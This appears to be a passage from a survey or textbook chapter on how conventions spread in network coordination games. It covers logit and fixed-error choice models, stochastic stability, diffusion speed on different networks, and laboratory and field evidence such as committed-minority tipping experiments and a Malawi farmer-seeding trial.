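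The table gives the probability of choosing A for a node with five neighbours when a = 3 and b = 2. The last column is for a node that chooses the worse action 5% of the time, however much payoff it loses by doing so, and chooses each action with equal probability at a tie.

| Neighbours on A | Payoff from A minus payoff from B | Logit, β = 0.2 | Logit, β = 0.6 | Fixed 5% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
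| 0 | −10 | 12% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 | −5 | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 10 | 88% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 5 | 15 | 95% | 99.99% | 95% |

In *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, Young describes a fixed-error rule under which a node picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise best responds. With ε = 10%, the node has a 5% chance of choosing the worse action. A logit node with β = 0.6 behaves almost identically when the worse action's payoff is 5 lower. When the payoff is 10 lower, the logit node errs about twenty times less often, while the fixed-error node errs as often as before.

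The logit formula also describes people who never make mistakes. Suppose each action's payoff varies a little from period to period for reasons an observer can't see, such as a software bug or a passing mood, and people best respond to the payoffs they actually face. If these shocks follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities follow the logit curve exactly. Normally distributed shocks give a very similar curve.

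A well-connected node's error rate depends heavily on whether shocks apply to its total payoff or to every interaction. Suppose 60% of a node's neighbours use A and β = 0.6. If one shock applies to the total payoff, a node with five neighbours chooses B once in 21 revisions, while a node with 50 does so about once in ten trillion. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, assume instead that a shock affects every interaction in a period equally. The total shock then grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, so the error rate depends only on the share using A.

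### Where the network spends its time

With errors, no pattern of choices is permanent, but the network spends more time in some patterns than in others. When nodes revise one at a time, each equally likely to be next, and follow the logit rule with the same β, the long-run share of time in each pattern is proportional to

exp(β(a + b)P),

where P is the potential from the section on who revises when.

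To see why, take two patterns that differ only in one node's action, which is B in pattern x and A in pattern y. The node is equally likely to get the next turn in either pattern. If it does, the network moves from x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) and from y to x with probability 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), so the move to A is e^(βΔ) times as likely as the move to B. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent if the network spends e^(βΔ) times as much time in y as in x. The formula gives exactly this ratio for every such pair, because Δ is (a + b) times the rise in P. Shares of time that balance every pair stay constant, and no other shares do, because errors let the network reach any pattern from any other.

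Adding the same constant to the exponent for every pattern changes no ratio. With a suitable constant, (a + b)P becomes

a × (number of links between two A-users) + b × (number of links between two B-users).

A network with L links spends exp(βL(a − b)) times as much time with every node on A as with every node on B.

On a ring of twelve nodes with a = 3 and b = 2, this ratio is e^(12β). At β = 0.6, it is about 1,300, all twelve nodes use A 53% of the time, and the average share of nodes using A is 90%. At β = 0.2, the ratio is only 11, all twelve nodes use A 1% of the time, and the average share is 58%, so no convention is really established with that much noise.

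As β grows, the network spends nearly all its time with everyone on the risk-dominant convention, the one with the larger gain from matching, even if the other convention would give everyone a higher payoff. In a stag hunt where the gain from matching is 1 for stag and 3 for hare, a ring of twelve hunters spends e^(24β) times as long with everyone hunting hare as with everyone hunting stag.

The exact formula fails if two linked nodes have different values of β or if nodes revise simultaneously. Results on other kinds of error show that the conclusion about rare errors holds more generally than the formula.

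### Counting mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and also Young in his 1993 paper, assumed that nodes make mistakes with a probability ε that does not depend on how much payoff they lose. A sequence of events that needs k mistakes then has probability of order εᵏ. As ε shrinks, the network spends most of its time at the conventions that take the most mistakes to leave and the fewest to reach. Game theorists call a pattern stochastically stable if its share of time does not vanish as mistakes become rare.

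Suppose 101 people all meet one another and q = 2/5. If everyone uses B, 40 mistakes at about the same time are enough to move everyone to A, because each remaining B-user then has 40 A-users among 100 contacts and switches under adopt-new. If everyone uses A, it takes 61 mistakes to bring the population back to B. The difference is 21, so the ratio of time spent on B to time spent on A shrinks roughly like ε²¹ as ε falls.

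Counting mistakes can fail to distinguish two conventions even when the payoff lost through those mistakes does distinguish them. Suppose a hub has ten contacts who know nobody else, again with a = 3 and b = 2. If everyone uses B and the hub switches to A by mistake, its contacts may all revise before it does and follow it to A. One mistake by the hub can likewise move everyone from A to B. Each convention is one mistake away from the other, so both are stochastically stable under fixed errors. Under the logit rule, the hub's mistake loses it a payoff of 20 in the first case and 30 in the second, and the network spends e^(10β) times as long with everyone using A as with everyone using B.

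Newton's *Building Stable Conventions* (2018) sets out which results hold on which networks. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and Young, proved that the risk-dominant convention is selected under fixed errors when everybody interacts with everybody. Blume proved that it is selected under the logit rule on any network. The question of fixed errors on any network stayed open until 2010, when Pęski showed that the risk-dominant convention is always stochastically stable, though, as with the hub, the other convention may be stochastically stable too.

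### People who follow different rules

A real population probably contains people who best respond, people who copy whoever is doing well, and people who alternate between the two. Newton found that if each person's rule meets a certain condition, the population as a whole ends up favouring A.

Suppose a node uses A in one situation and B in a second, and every node that uses B in the first situation uses A in the second. A rule is asymmetric towards A if, as errors become rare, the node is never more likely to leave A in the first situation than to adopt it in the second. For example, when a = 3 and b = 2, a node on A with three neighbours on A and two on B would lose 5 by switching to B. If all these actions are reversed, the node uses B with two neighbours on A and three on B, and switching to A would leave its payoff unchanged.

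Newton proved that if every person's rule is asymmetric towards A, the state in which everyone uses A is stochastically stable. The result also holds when different people follow different rules, when one person alternates between rules, and when people revise together. The table gives sufficient conditions for some common rules.

| How the node chooses | What A must satisfy |
| --- | --- |
| Best response, with errors that become no more likely as they cost the node more | A is risk-dominant |
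| The same, but counting neighbours' gains and losses too | A is risk-dominant, and a neighbour equally likely to use either convention earns at least as much on average if the node uses A |
| Copying the convention of the highest earner, or leaving one's convention when it pays badly | A is payoff-dominant, and in a mismatch the A-user earns at least as much as the B-user |

In the basic game, where a mismatch gives both players zero, the convention with the higher matching payoff meets every condition in the table, so any mixture of these rules favours it. In the stag hunt, hare is risk-dominant, but hunting hare harms a neighbour who might hunt stag. Stag is payoff-dominant, but a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0 while the hare hunter gets 3. Newton's theorem therefore shows that selfish best responders end up hunting hare, but it does not determine the outcome for a population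 in which some people imitate or care about their neighbours.

The argument fails for some forms of imitation, even in the basic game. If people copy the convention with the higher average payoff, one more A-user in a badly connected position can lower A's average payoff and make others less likely to adopt A.

Different preferences can also prevent any single convention from prevailing. Neary and Newton derived their result about such preferences for logit play, using the potential of separate parts of a network. For example, suppose two groups each contain 20 people who all know one another, which makes 190 links per group, and ten links join the groups. One group gains 3 from matching on A and 2 from matching on B, and the other group's gains are the reverse.

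Suppose everyone starts on B and the first group moves to A. Each of the group's 190 internal links gains 1 and each of its ten links to the other group loses 2, so the exponent in the formula for the time spent in each state rises by 170 times β. Moving the second group to A as well would lower the exponent by the same amount. The network therefore spends nearly all its time with each group on its preferred convention.

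If the gains are 2.55 and 2.45 instead, the first group's move adds 19 and subtracts 24.5, so the network spends more time on a single convention. With 30 people in each group and still ten links between the groups, the move adds 43.5 and subtracts 24.5, so the groups again use different conventions more of the time.

### A ring and a crowd

The long-run result is useful only if the population reaches it within people's lifetimes. Ellison's 1993 paper compared a population in which everyone meets everyone with a ring on which people meet only those within a fixed distance. According to Montanari and Saberi's *The spread of innovations in social networks* (2010), the time to reach the risk-dominant convention grows exponentially with the number of people in the first case but is fairly short on the ring. Ellison concluded that history determines the outcome when everyone interacts with everyone,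 while the pressure towards the risk-dominant convention can be decisive when people interact with a few neighbours.

Suppose each person has two meetings per period, with a = 3, b = 2 and β = 2. On a ring, each person always meets the same two neighbours, while in a crowd of 100, each person meets two people drawn at random. In both cases, a person who sees nobody using A chooses it about once in 3,000 revisions.

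On the ring, one such error gives each neighbour one A-user out of two, and a neighbour who then revises chooses A with probability 88%. If either neighbour switches to A before the person who erred switches back, the two adjacent A-users each have a reason to keep using A. Roughly 60% of isolated errors produce such a run, which then tends to grow by about three nodes at each end every four periods. Errors occur all along the ring and the runs meet, so half the people use A after about 70 revisions each, whether the ring has a thousand people or a billion.

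In the crowd, one error raises the share of A-users to only 1%. A becomes the better choice only when about 40 people use it at once, and until then each of them is almost certain to switch back at the next revision. The expected wait is more than 10⁴⁰ revisions per person, and it grows exponentially with the size of the crowd. Both populations have the same payoffs and error rates, and the long-run formula favours A in both.

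### Small groups that can hold a convention

On the ring, A succeeds because a few adjacent people can keep it going by themselves. *Diffusion in Social Networks*, an earlier paper by Young, generalises this to other networks. It shows that if people interact in small enough close-knit groups, the expected wait until almost everyone uses the risk-dominant convention has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of people or their starting conventions. A group is close-knit if its members have a large share of their interactions with one another.

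Young's later version of the condition is easy to test. A group is autonomous if, when everyone outside it is held on B and its members revise with rare errors, the members are all using A nearly all the time in the long run. Holding outsiders on B is the worst case, since A-users outside the group can only help A spread within it. Young proved that diffusion is fast in any collection of networks where every node belongs to an autonomous group of at most some fixed size.

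Under logit play, the potential shows how large the group must be. With a = 3 and b = 2, when the group moves to A, each link inside it adds 1 to the potential and each link to an outsider subtracts 2. A run of k people on a ring has k − 1 internal links and two outside ones, so the potential changes by k − 5. This is positive from k = 6, so six adjacent people are enough. On the square grid, a k by k block has 2k(k − 1) internal links and 4k outside ones, so the potential changes by 2k² − 10k, and a six by six block is enough.

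Young's definition of fast diffusion also requires A to stay in use. Young measures the time until at least a target share of people use A and, with high probability, at least that share will be using it at any later date. Too much noise makes this time infinite, because people keep abandoning A. With too little noise, groups may wait exponentially long for the errors that start the switch to A. In Young's account, diffusion is fast in absolute terms only at intermediate noise levels.

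A larger improvement also makes it easier for A to take hold. On the grid, a small patch of A-users has many outside links for its size, so the first adoptions lower the total, and the process has to get past the lowest point by chance. With a = 3, the lowest point on the easiest route is −16, when seven people use A. With a = 2.2, it is −48, when 111 do. When errors are rare, a given neighbourhood is less likely to get past the lowest point with a = 2.2 than with a = 3, by a factor of about e^(32β). Young infers that successful social innovations tend to come in large jumps, since a major advance may overtake several small ones that have not yet caught on.

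### Networks on which the wait is long

Montanari and Saberi derived the waiting time at low noise for any network. Each order of converting the nodes to A has a worst point, where the links between A-users and B-users most outweigh the advantage A has gained from the nodes already converted. The easiest route is the order with the mildest worst point, and they call the size of that worst point the tilted cutwidth. The waiting time is exponential in β times the tilted cutwidth of the part of the network where it is largest. The easiest route never requires anyone to go back to B, so A gains more and more users over time.

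The results for particular networks assume that A is risk-dominant and that errors are very rare:

| Network of n nodes | Worst point on the easiest route |
| --- | --- |
| Links only between nodes close together in a space of fixed dimension, such as a grid | stays bounded as n grows |
| Random network with at least three neighbours each, if A's advantage is small | grows in proportion to n |
| Grid plus random long links that become rare quickly with distance | grows at least like log n / log log n, if A's advantage is not too large |
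| Grid plus random long links that become rare slowly with distance, if A's advantage is small | grows in proportion to n |

Random networks are slow to switch to A because every group has many outside links. In a network with four neighbours per node and almost no small loops, a connected group of k nodes has k − 1 internal links and 2k + 2 outside ones. With a = 3 and b = 2, the total is −3k − 5, which keeps falling as the group grows. For a group of 36 the total is −113, compared with +12 for a six-by-six block on the grid. A would have to spread by chance to a sizeable fraction of the network before best responses began to help it.

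In simulations on a line of 1,000 nodes with three long links each and a = 3b, Montanari and Saberi found that the waiting time rose sharply as the long links reached further. In epidemic models, longer links speed up the spread, because a virus needs only one contact and long links carry it to new places. Disease is therefore a poor guide to how conventions spread, at least when a convention needs contact with several adopters to spread.

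If the two conventions are equally good, even a grid is slow to change, because a larger patch of A-users has no advantage to offset its longer border. The time then depends on the network's plain cutwidth. For any order of converting the nodes, there is a largest number of links that ever run between converted and unconverted nodes, and the cutwidth is the smallest such number over all orders. It is 2 on a ring and about k on a k by k grid. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) uses the cutwidth to bound how long the starting pattern still matters under logit play on any network. On a square grid of n nodes, this time grows like the exponential of √n, while Montanari and Saberi expect only a power of n as soon as A has any advantage.

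Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, found the same gap between long-run and observable behavior when nodes have different thresholds. On large random networks, universal use of the better convention can be stochastically stable well outside the conditions under which a small seed could start a cascade. But when noise is low, play can still get stuck in one of the poorer equilibria, whose number grows exponentially with the population.

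Xia and colleagues found that, without errors, clustered networks need more switches before they settle on an equilibrium. This is consistent with Young's result, because the equilibrium need not be A. A random network may settle quickly on B and then stay there.

### Limits that hold on any network

Montanari and Saberi let errors become rare while the payoffs stay fixed. Kreindler and Young instead hold the error rate at a realistic level and ask how much better A must be to spread quickly on any network. As in the model of Ye and colleagues, matching on B pays 1 and matching on A pays 1 + α, so α is a/b − 1. The initial error rate, the probability that a person chooses A when no neighbour does, is 1/(1 + e^β). Everyone starts on B, and they measure time in revisions per person.

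Suppose first that everyone has the same number of neighbours. The average person's share of neighbours on A then equals the share of A-users in the population, x. Some people see a larger share than x and some a smaller one, and their responses lie on the S-curve. Now consider the highest convex curve that never rises above the S-curve. Because it is convex, its average height over the shares people see is at least its height at x. The share of people who will choose A is therefore at least the height of the convex curve at x, wherever the A-users are in the network.

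If this height exceeds x for every x up to 1/2, the number of A-users tends to rise while they are a minority. The expected wait for a majority is less than 0.42/μ, where μ is the amount by which the new curve's height at 1/2 exceeds 1/2. In networks where people have different numbers of neighbours, the upper bound is 1/μ, and it applies to a majority weighted by each person's number of neighbours.

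With an initial error rate of at least 5%, A spreads quickly on every network if it is more than 83% better (α > 0.83). At an error rate of exactly 5%, A takes at most 80 revisions per person to spread when α = 1.5 and at most 55 when α = 2. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, 60 revisions are enough at α = 1.1. In one example, a technology twice as good as the old one becomes widespread in less than seven months if people reconsider weekly and start with a 10% error rate.

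In the running example, a = 3 and b = 2, so α is 0.5. At an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a limit of about 63 revisions per person. At 5%, the new curve falls below 1/2 and there is no limit, so on some networks the wait may be very long.

An older guarantee by Young requires α to exceed D − 2, where D is the largest number of neighbours anyone has, so that one neighbour using A is enough to persuade anyone to switch. With 50 neighbours, A would have to be more than 49 times as good as B. Kreindler and Young's condition is far weaker because moderate noise does much to spread A, but it assumes that people with many neighbours err as often as people with few. If people with more neighbours erred less often, as they do when payoffs add up across neighbours, no fixed α would be enough for very well-connected populations.

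In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) extended the result to networks with one-way influence and to networks that change over time, counting every person equally. The response curve r(x) is the probability that a person chooses A when a share x of their neighbours use it. They allow any curve that rises with x and is greater than x times r(1) for every x below 1. One can then draw a straight line that starts above zero, never goes above the curve, and meets it at x = 1.

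People who followed this line would behave as if, at each revision, they either tossed a biased coin or copied a randomly chosen neighbour. Every copied choice traces back through neighbours to a coin toss or to somebody's original use of B. The expected share of people whose current choice traces back to a coin toss rises at the same rate on every network, so the limit holds on every network. A result on sums of random variables then ensures that the tosses favour A often enough, however unevenly people's choices depend on them. People who follow the true curve adopt A at least as readily, so the limit applies to them too.

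Let L₀ be the height at which the line starts and s the share at which it crosses the diagonal, where the probability of choosing A equals the share already using it. The expected wait until a share t of the population uses A, for any t below s, is at most

(7.2/L₀)(1 + ln(s/(s − t))).

With a = 3, b = 2 and a 10% initial error rate, L₀ is about 0.068 and s about 0.65, so half the population uses A within about 260 revisions per person on any network. On large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, a sharper formula gives about 14. The first figure is almost twenty times larger because it assumes nothing about the network.

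When r(t) is below t, the wait for A to reach a share t can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours each person has, at least when everyone has the same number. A star, where one hub is linked to everyone else, is an exception. A single error is enough for the hub to adopt A. Everyone else's only neighbour then plays A, so A reaches any share below r(1) within a time that does not depend on the size of the star.

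However, the star loses A just as easily. When the hub returns to B, its contacts follow, and the expected time until fewer than half the people use A also has a bound that does not depend on the population size. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Arieli and colleagues found that the time until the share using A falls below any given level less than s grows exponentially with the population.

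## What people do in experiments and in the field

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and the network, so researchers can calculate each participant's threshold and check every choice against it. In the field, researchers rarely know the payoffs, so they have to infer thresholds from what people do.

### Individual choices

Mäs and Nax (2016) found in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* that 96% of the choices in a network experiment were myopic best responses. Mäs and Helbing (2020) describe the experiment's design in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*. The 260 participants played in groups of 20 for 150 rounds. Each had four neighbours on a ring-shaped network, and all 20 chose red or blue at the same time. Participants earned 1 unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half of each group also earned a bonus for choosing red, and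 the other half for choosing blue, whatever their neighbours did.

Like the standing benefit in Young's model, the bonus moves the threshold away from one half. In groups with a bonus of 1, a participant did better with the less preferred colour only if at least three of the four neighbours used it (q = 5/8). With a bonus of 3, all four had to use it (q = 7/8), and neither bonus ever produced a tie between the two colours.

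Participants saw only their neighbours' previous choices. They did not know the network's shape, the other players' payoffs or the number of rounds. Mäs and Helbing withheld this information to make it hard for participants to follow any other rule, so the 96% comes from people who had little other information to use.

The 96% also includes many easy choices. Once a whole group uses one colour, a participant who repeats their last choice is also best responding. Choices near the threshold are a harder test, and people were less reliable there. Deviations were rarer when they lowered the payoff more, roughly as under logit response, and Mäs and Helbing estimated β at 1.5. At that value, a person picks the worse colour 18% of the time when its payoff is 1 unit lower, 1% of the time when it is 3 units lower, and 0.06% of the time when it is 5 units lower.

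In Lim and Neary (2016), *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, 240 participants in groups of 20 chose between two symbols, # and &, and each played against everyone else in their group for 200 rounds. In one treatment, 11 members of each group earned 0.57 for a match on # and 0.43 for a match on &, and the other nine earned 0.33 and 0.67. The threshold for choosing # was therefore 0.43 of the others for the first type, or nine of 19, and 0.67 for the second, or 13. Over all treatments, more than 92% of choices were best responses to the others' choices in the previous round.

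Deviations from best response were not random. Participants who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, while those who had just best responded deviated 3–4% of the time. When # was the better choice for everybody, deviations made up 18–35% of choices by players who preferred &, and 1–7% of choices by players who preferred #. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to show that they were unhappy with the current convention.

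These deviations changed how whole groups behaved. In the first treatment, every session began at a pattern from which strict best responders would have gone straight to an equilibrium and stayed there. But groups in all three treatments kept moving from near one equilibrium to near another, between 5 and 27 times per session.

The two experiments produced different findings about errors. Lim and Neary found that the chance of a deviation did not depend on how much the deviation paid, which contradicts logit response. They point out that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six possible payoff levels, while their own experiment had 40 for each type of player. But in their own pooled data, people deviated less when the best response paid more, and this pattern came from the third treatment and was absent in the other two.

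Part of the error may come from misperceiving the payoffs. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, matched people at random in pairs for 300 rounds. Each person chose whether to invest, which paid more if the partner also invested. One payoff, θ, changed from round to round, and a higher θ raised the threshold for investing. Investment fell gradually as θ rose, and choices were noisier when θ varied over a wider range. In a second experiment, people played against a computer whose strategy they knew, so they had no reason to be uncertain about the other player. They still made errors, and Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half of the noise in the first experiment came from imprecise perception of the payoffs. These games had no network, but the results suggest that a person's error rate depends partly on which payoffs that person is used to seeing.

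### Even and odd numbers of neighbours

A person's neighbours can split evenly between two conventions only if there is an even number of them. *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (Broere, Buskens and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this matters. Its 240 participants played in groups of 20, for 20 rounds on each of three fixed networks. One network was random, one had tight clusters, and one had a few very well-connected nodes. Each participant preferred one of two colours and earned 10 for matching a neighbour on it and 8 for matching on the other.

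In the pooled data, having an even number of neighbours raised the odds that a participant chose the preferred colour by a factor of about 1.2. Ties do not explain this effect, because the threshold for the preferred colour is 8/18, or 4/9, so a tie can occur only when the number of neighbours is a multiple of nine. The average participant had fewer than four neighbours.

Rounding does explain it. For anyone with up to eight neighbours, 4/9 of them rounds up to these numbers:

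| Neighbours | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for the preferred colour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of neighbours | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 57% | 50% |

People with an even number of neighbours need half of them to choose their preferred colour for it to pay more, and people with an odd number need more than half. With two neighbours on each colour, a participant earns 20 from the preferred colour and 16 from the other, whereas the two would tie if both colours paid 10 per neighbour. The small difference in payoffs settles every even split in favour of the person's own preference, much as small differences in taste do on a ring.

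The rule also implies a small effect, because it operates only when neighbours are evenly split, which is rare once a group has nearly agreed. The evidence is correspondingly weak. When the three networks were analysed separately, only the clustered one showed the effect, with odds 2.8 times as high. The estimates for the other two had the opposite sign and were not statistically significant. There was only one network of each kind, so a few unusual positions could have affected the results.

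Broere and colleagues also simulated players who gradually learn to choose what would have paid best in the previous round. For the last five rounds, the simulation correctly predicted 96% of choices on the network with well-connected nodes, 76% on the clustered network and 59% on the random one, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the network with well-connected nodes, the preferences of the best-connected people usually determined the outcome. On the random network, half of the groups had not settled after 20 rounds, and small chance events early on probably decided which colour won.

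### Whole groups

A rule that describes 96% of choices can still fail to predict what a group does. In one network studied by Mäs and Helbing, each participant was linked to the two nearest people on either side, and people in adjacent positions preferred different colours. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, two of each person's four neighbours have the same colour as them. Under strict best response, nobody switches, whether the bonus is 1 or 3.

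All three groups with a bonus of 3 kept this mixed pattern for 150 rounds, while all three groups with a bonus of 1 soon agreed on a single colour. With a bonus of 1, two deviations from the rule are enough to start the spread of one colour. Suppose that participants 2 and 20, who prefer blue and are linked to each other, both try red. Each now has three neighbours on red and keeps it. Participants 4 and 18 then also have three neighbours on red and switch, and red spreads round the ring. With a bonus of 3, participants 2 and 20 would switch back to blue at once, because no participant who prefers blue has four neighbours on red. Simulations with logit errors gave the same results for both bonuses, so deviations from the rule decided the outcome only when the bonus was 1.

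Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, used a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | Neighbour chooses efficient action | Neighbour chooses safe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient action | 5 | 1 |
| Safe action | 4 | 3 |

The gains from matching are 1 on the efficient action and 2 on the safe one, so the threshold for the efficient action is 2/3. Everyone had five neighbours, so the efficient action was a best response only if at least four of them chose it. The 80 participants played in groups of 20, for 30 rounds on each of four networks. Two of the networks were random. The other two consisted of four clusters of five people, in which each person was linked to everyone else in the cluster and to one person outside it.

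Participants did not switch sharply at four neighbours. Below that threshold, each additional neighbour on the efficient action raised the probability of choosing it by 12 percentage points on the random networks and 16 on the others. Passing the threshold added another 7 to 9 points, where strict best response would add 100. A person's own previous choice had a much larger effect. Those who had chosen the efficient action in the last round were 50 to 57 points more likely to choose it again. Antonioni and colleagues conclude that their participants did not use pure best response.

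Rejecting an exact rule is compatible with agreement rates above 90% elsewhere, because a few systematic departures are enough to reject it. A smooth average response curve also does not show that each person responds smoothly, since the average would rise gradually even if people followed their own thresholds exactly, as long as those thresholds differed. Antonioni and colleagues could not tell whether the strong effect of the previous choice came from habit or from such lasting differences between people.

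About 85% of participants chose the efficient action in the first round. On a large random network, the chance that at least four of five neighbours do so is then 83.5%, so strict best response would reduce the share to about 84%, then 81%, then 75%, and eventually to zero. But in the experiment, nearly everybody ended up choosing the efficient action. Simulated best responders on the experiment's networks chose it about 31% less often on the random networks than on those with tight groups, while participants chose it equally often on both. Simulations that used the participants' response curve reproduced their result.

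Frey, Corten and Buskens (2013), in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, also found that people in groups of six favoured the efficient action although it was risk-dominated. Experienced groups quickly settled on this payoff-dominant convention. Inexperienced groups reached agreement by adjusting to one another, and the shape of the network did not affect how likely they were to reach the payoff-dominant convention.

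These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that rare errors favour the risk-dominant convention in the long run. Antonioni's groups played only 30 rounds per network, so their results are weak evidence about the long run. Frey and colleagues provide more direct evidence by looking at how people react when somebody deviates from an established convention. The reactions did not support the idea that errors push a group towards the safer action.

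Rings are the best place to test the prediction because a single error there can quickly spread the risk-dominant action. Antonioni and colleagues review the earlier experiments, whose results are mixed. In one by Keser and colleagues, people on a ring mostly ended up on the risk-dominant action and people in a fully mixed group on the payoff-dominant one, as Ellison's theory implies. In another by My and colleagues, rings of eight people often stayed on the payoff-dominant action, and the most common choice in the first round strongly influenced the outcome. Most of Cassar's 18-person networks, which had the same threshold of 2/3 and an average of four neighbours per person, also began and ended on the payoff-dominant action.

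The threshold still affects which convention a group reaches. In stag hunt experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues (2021), summarised by Frydman and Nunnari, lowering the threshold for the efficient action substantially increased coordination on it. People can still choose the efficient action at a threshold of 2/3 when most of them expect others to choose it from the start, but they probably expect this less often when the threshold is higher.

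### A committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon agreed on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name, as fixed seeds do.

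The five groups in which the confederates made up less than 25% of the population kept the old name. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted it, and at 31% everyone did. In one pair of groups, one additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a group's convention, but 25% was not any participant's threshold. Matching on any name paid the same, so a best responder would switch only after expecting more than half of future partners to use the new name. Centola and colleagues assumed that people base this expectation on roughly their last 12 partners, and this model predicted 80% of choices.

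Thresholds of one half can produce a tipping point of about a quarter. Suppose everyone who is not committed to the new name uses whichever name was more common among their last 12 partners, and flips a coin if there were six of each. When 32% of all people use the new name, about 10% of the uncommitted will use it because of the partners they happened to meet. If 24.2% of the population is committed, that 10% adds about 7.8% of the population, which brings the total to 32%, and use can stay at that level. If the committed minority is slightly larger, the rule leads more people to use the new name than already do, whatever the current level, so the new name takes over. Simulations by Centola and colleagues gave a tipping point of 24.3% for large populations.

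The tipping point varies with the setting. In the model, longer memories raise it, although it stays well below half. In a short experiment with groups of 20 to 30, any minority between about 20% and 30% might succeed or fail, and ten groups are too few to locate the tipping point precisely. Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect 25% to be universal.

Everyone in these groups could meet everyone else, according to Centola and colleagues' supplementary material. On a sparse network, the positions of the committed people would matter too. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed minorities moving about on grids and small-world networks, where each ordinary person follows the majority of the neighbours seen recently. In many of their settings, the minority always won given enough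 time, and its size mainly affected how long this took. A slow success can therefore look like a failure in an experiment that stops after a fixed number of rounds.

### Farmers in Malawi

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested a threshold model in 200 villages in Malawi. The new practice was pit planting, according to the trial's registration. Before the trial began, the researchers mapped the villages' social networks and simulated how the practice would spread from different pairs or groups of farmers. They then trained the farmers selected through the simulations.

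Beaman and colleagues picked the seed farmers in some villages on the assumption that a person adopts after learning from one contact, and in others on the assumption that a person needs to learn from several. They compared these methods with two simpler ones, which were to let the government's agricultural adviser choose and to use the distance between households as a stand-in for the network.

If one adopting contact is enough to persuade a farmer, the best seeds are farmers who reach different people. If it takes two, seeds with no contacts in common persuade nobody, so the best seeds are farmers who share many contacts.

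Beaman and colleagues followed adoption for three years and found that choosing central farmers helped the practice spread. The results fitted a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt. Choosing farmers based on the network could work better than the traditional approach.

The trial is good evidence that one adopting contact is often too few, since it assigned methods to villages at random. It is weaker evidence about coordination games, because a farmer's pits hold water whether or not the neighbours dig any. The neighbours mattered as a source of information, as they did for the Iowa farmers who planted hybrid corn. The threshold is then the amount of evidence a farmer wants, and there is no reason for it to equal b/(a + b).

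### Why thresholds are hard to measure

Measuring a person's threshold as the share of neighbours who had already switched when that person switched usually gives too high a figure, because people do not reconsider every time a neighbour switches.

Suppose a node has ten neighbours and adopts A once four of them use it. Its neighbours adopt one at a time, and the node has a 50% chance of reconsidering between one adoption and the next. Half the time, it adopts when four neighbours have done so, a quarter of the time when five have, and so on. On average, it adopts when about five neighbours have, which suggests a threshold of 50% instead of the true 40%. If the chance of reconsidering is only 25%, the average rises to about 6.5 neighbours. Rounding the threshold up to a whole number of neighbours adds to the error, especially for nodes with few neighbours.

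A researcher who knows when people reconsider can estimate their thresholds more precisely. If somebody declined A when three neighbours used it and adopted it when five did, the threshold is four or five neighbours. But most records contain only the date of adoption. They omit people who never adopt, including those with the highest thresholds, so the estimated average for the whole population is too low. Also, a person who adopts by mistake or for private reasons appears to have a threshold equal to the share of neighbours using A at the time.

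In their urn experiment, Lazzaro and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking every participant what they would do at each possible number of adopting peers. This gives each participant's full pattern of responses at once, but only for a hypothetical choice or one with small stakes.

It is also hard to tell influence from similarity. Friends tend to have similar jobs, tastes and incomes, so they may adopt the same program for the same reasons without affecting each other. Suppose two offices have ten people each, and nobody pays attention to what colleagues use. Eight people in the first office and two in the second adopt a new program because they need it for their work. The average adopter still has 64% of colleagues on the new program, and the average non-adopter has 36%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that people adopt when about half of their colleagues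 have.

Random assignment separates the influence of neighbours from their similarity. Adoption dates cannot do this, because similar people may adopt at different times. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter places people on the network at random, so neighbours have no more in common than strangers. In Malawi, researchers randomly assigned the method used to pick each village's first adopters. Both designs can show that people respond to others. Laboratory experiments can also show the share of neighbours at which best response would have people switch, but only with payoffs that the experimenter invented.

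### Imitation, habit and foresight

Two people can follow different rules and still make the same choice in most rounds. To tell the rules apart, researchers need situations in which the rules lead to different choices.

In the game of Antonioni and colleagues, copying the most successful neighbour can lead to a different choice than best response. A person with three neighbours on the efficient action earns 17 by choosing it and 18 by choosing the safe one, so the best response is the safe action. But if one of those three neighbours has four neighbours on the efficient action, that neighbour earns 21, and nobody on the safe action can earn more than 20. Someone who copies the highest earner would then choose the efficient action, which would explain why groups reach it so often.

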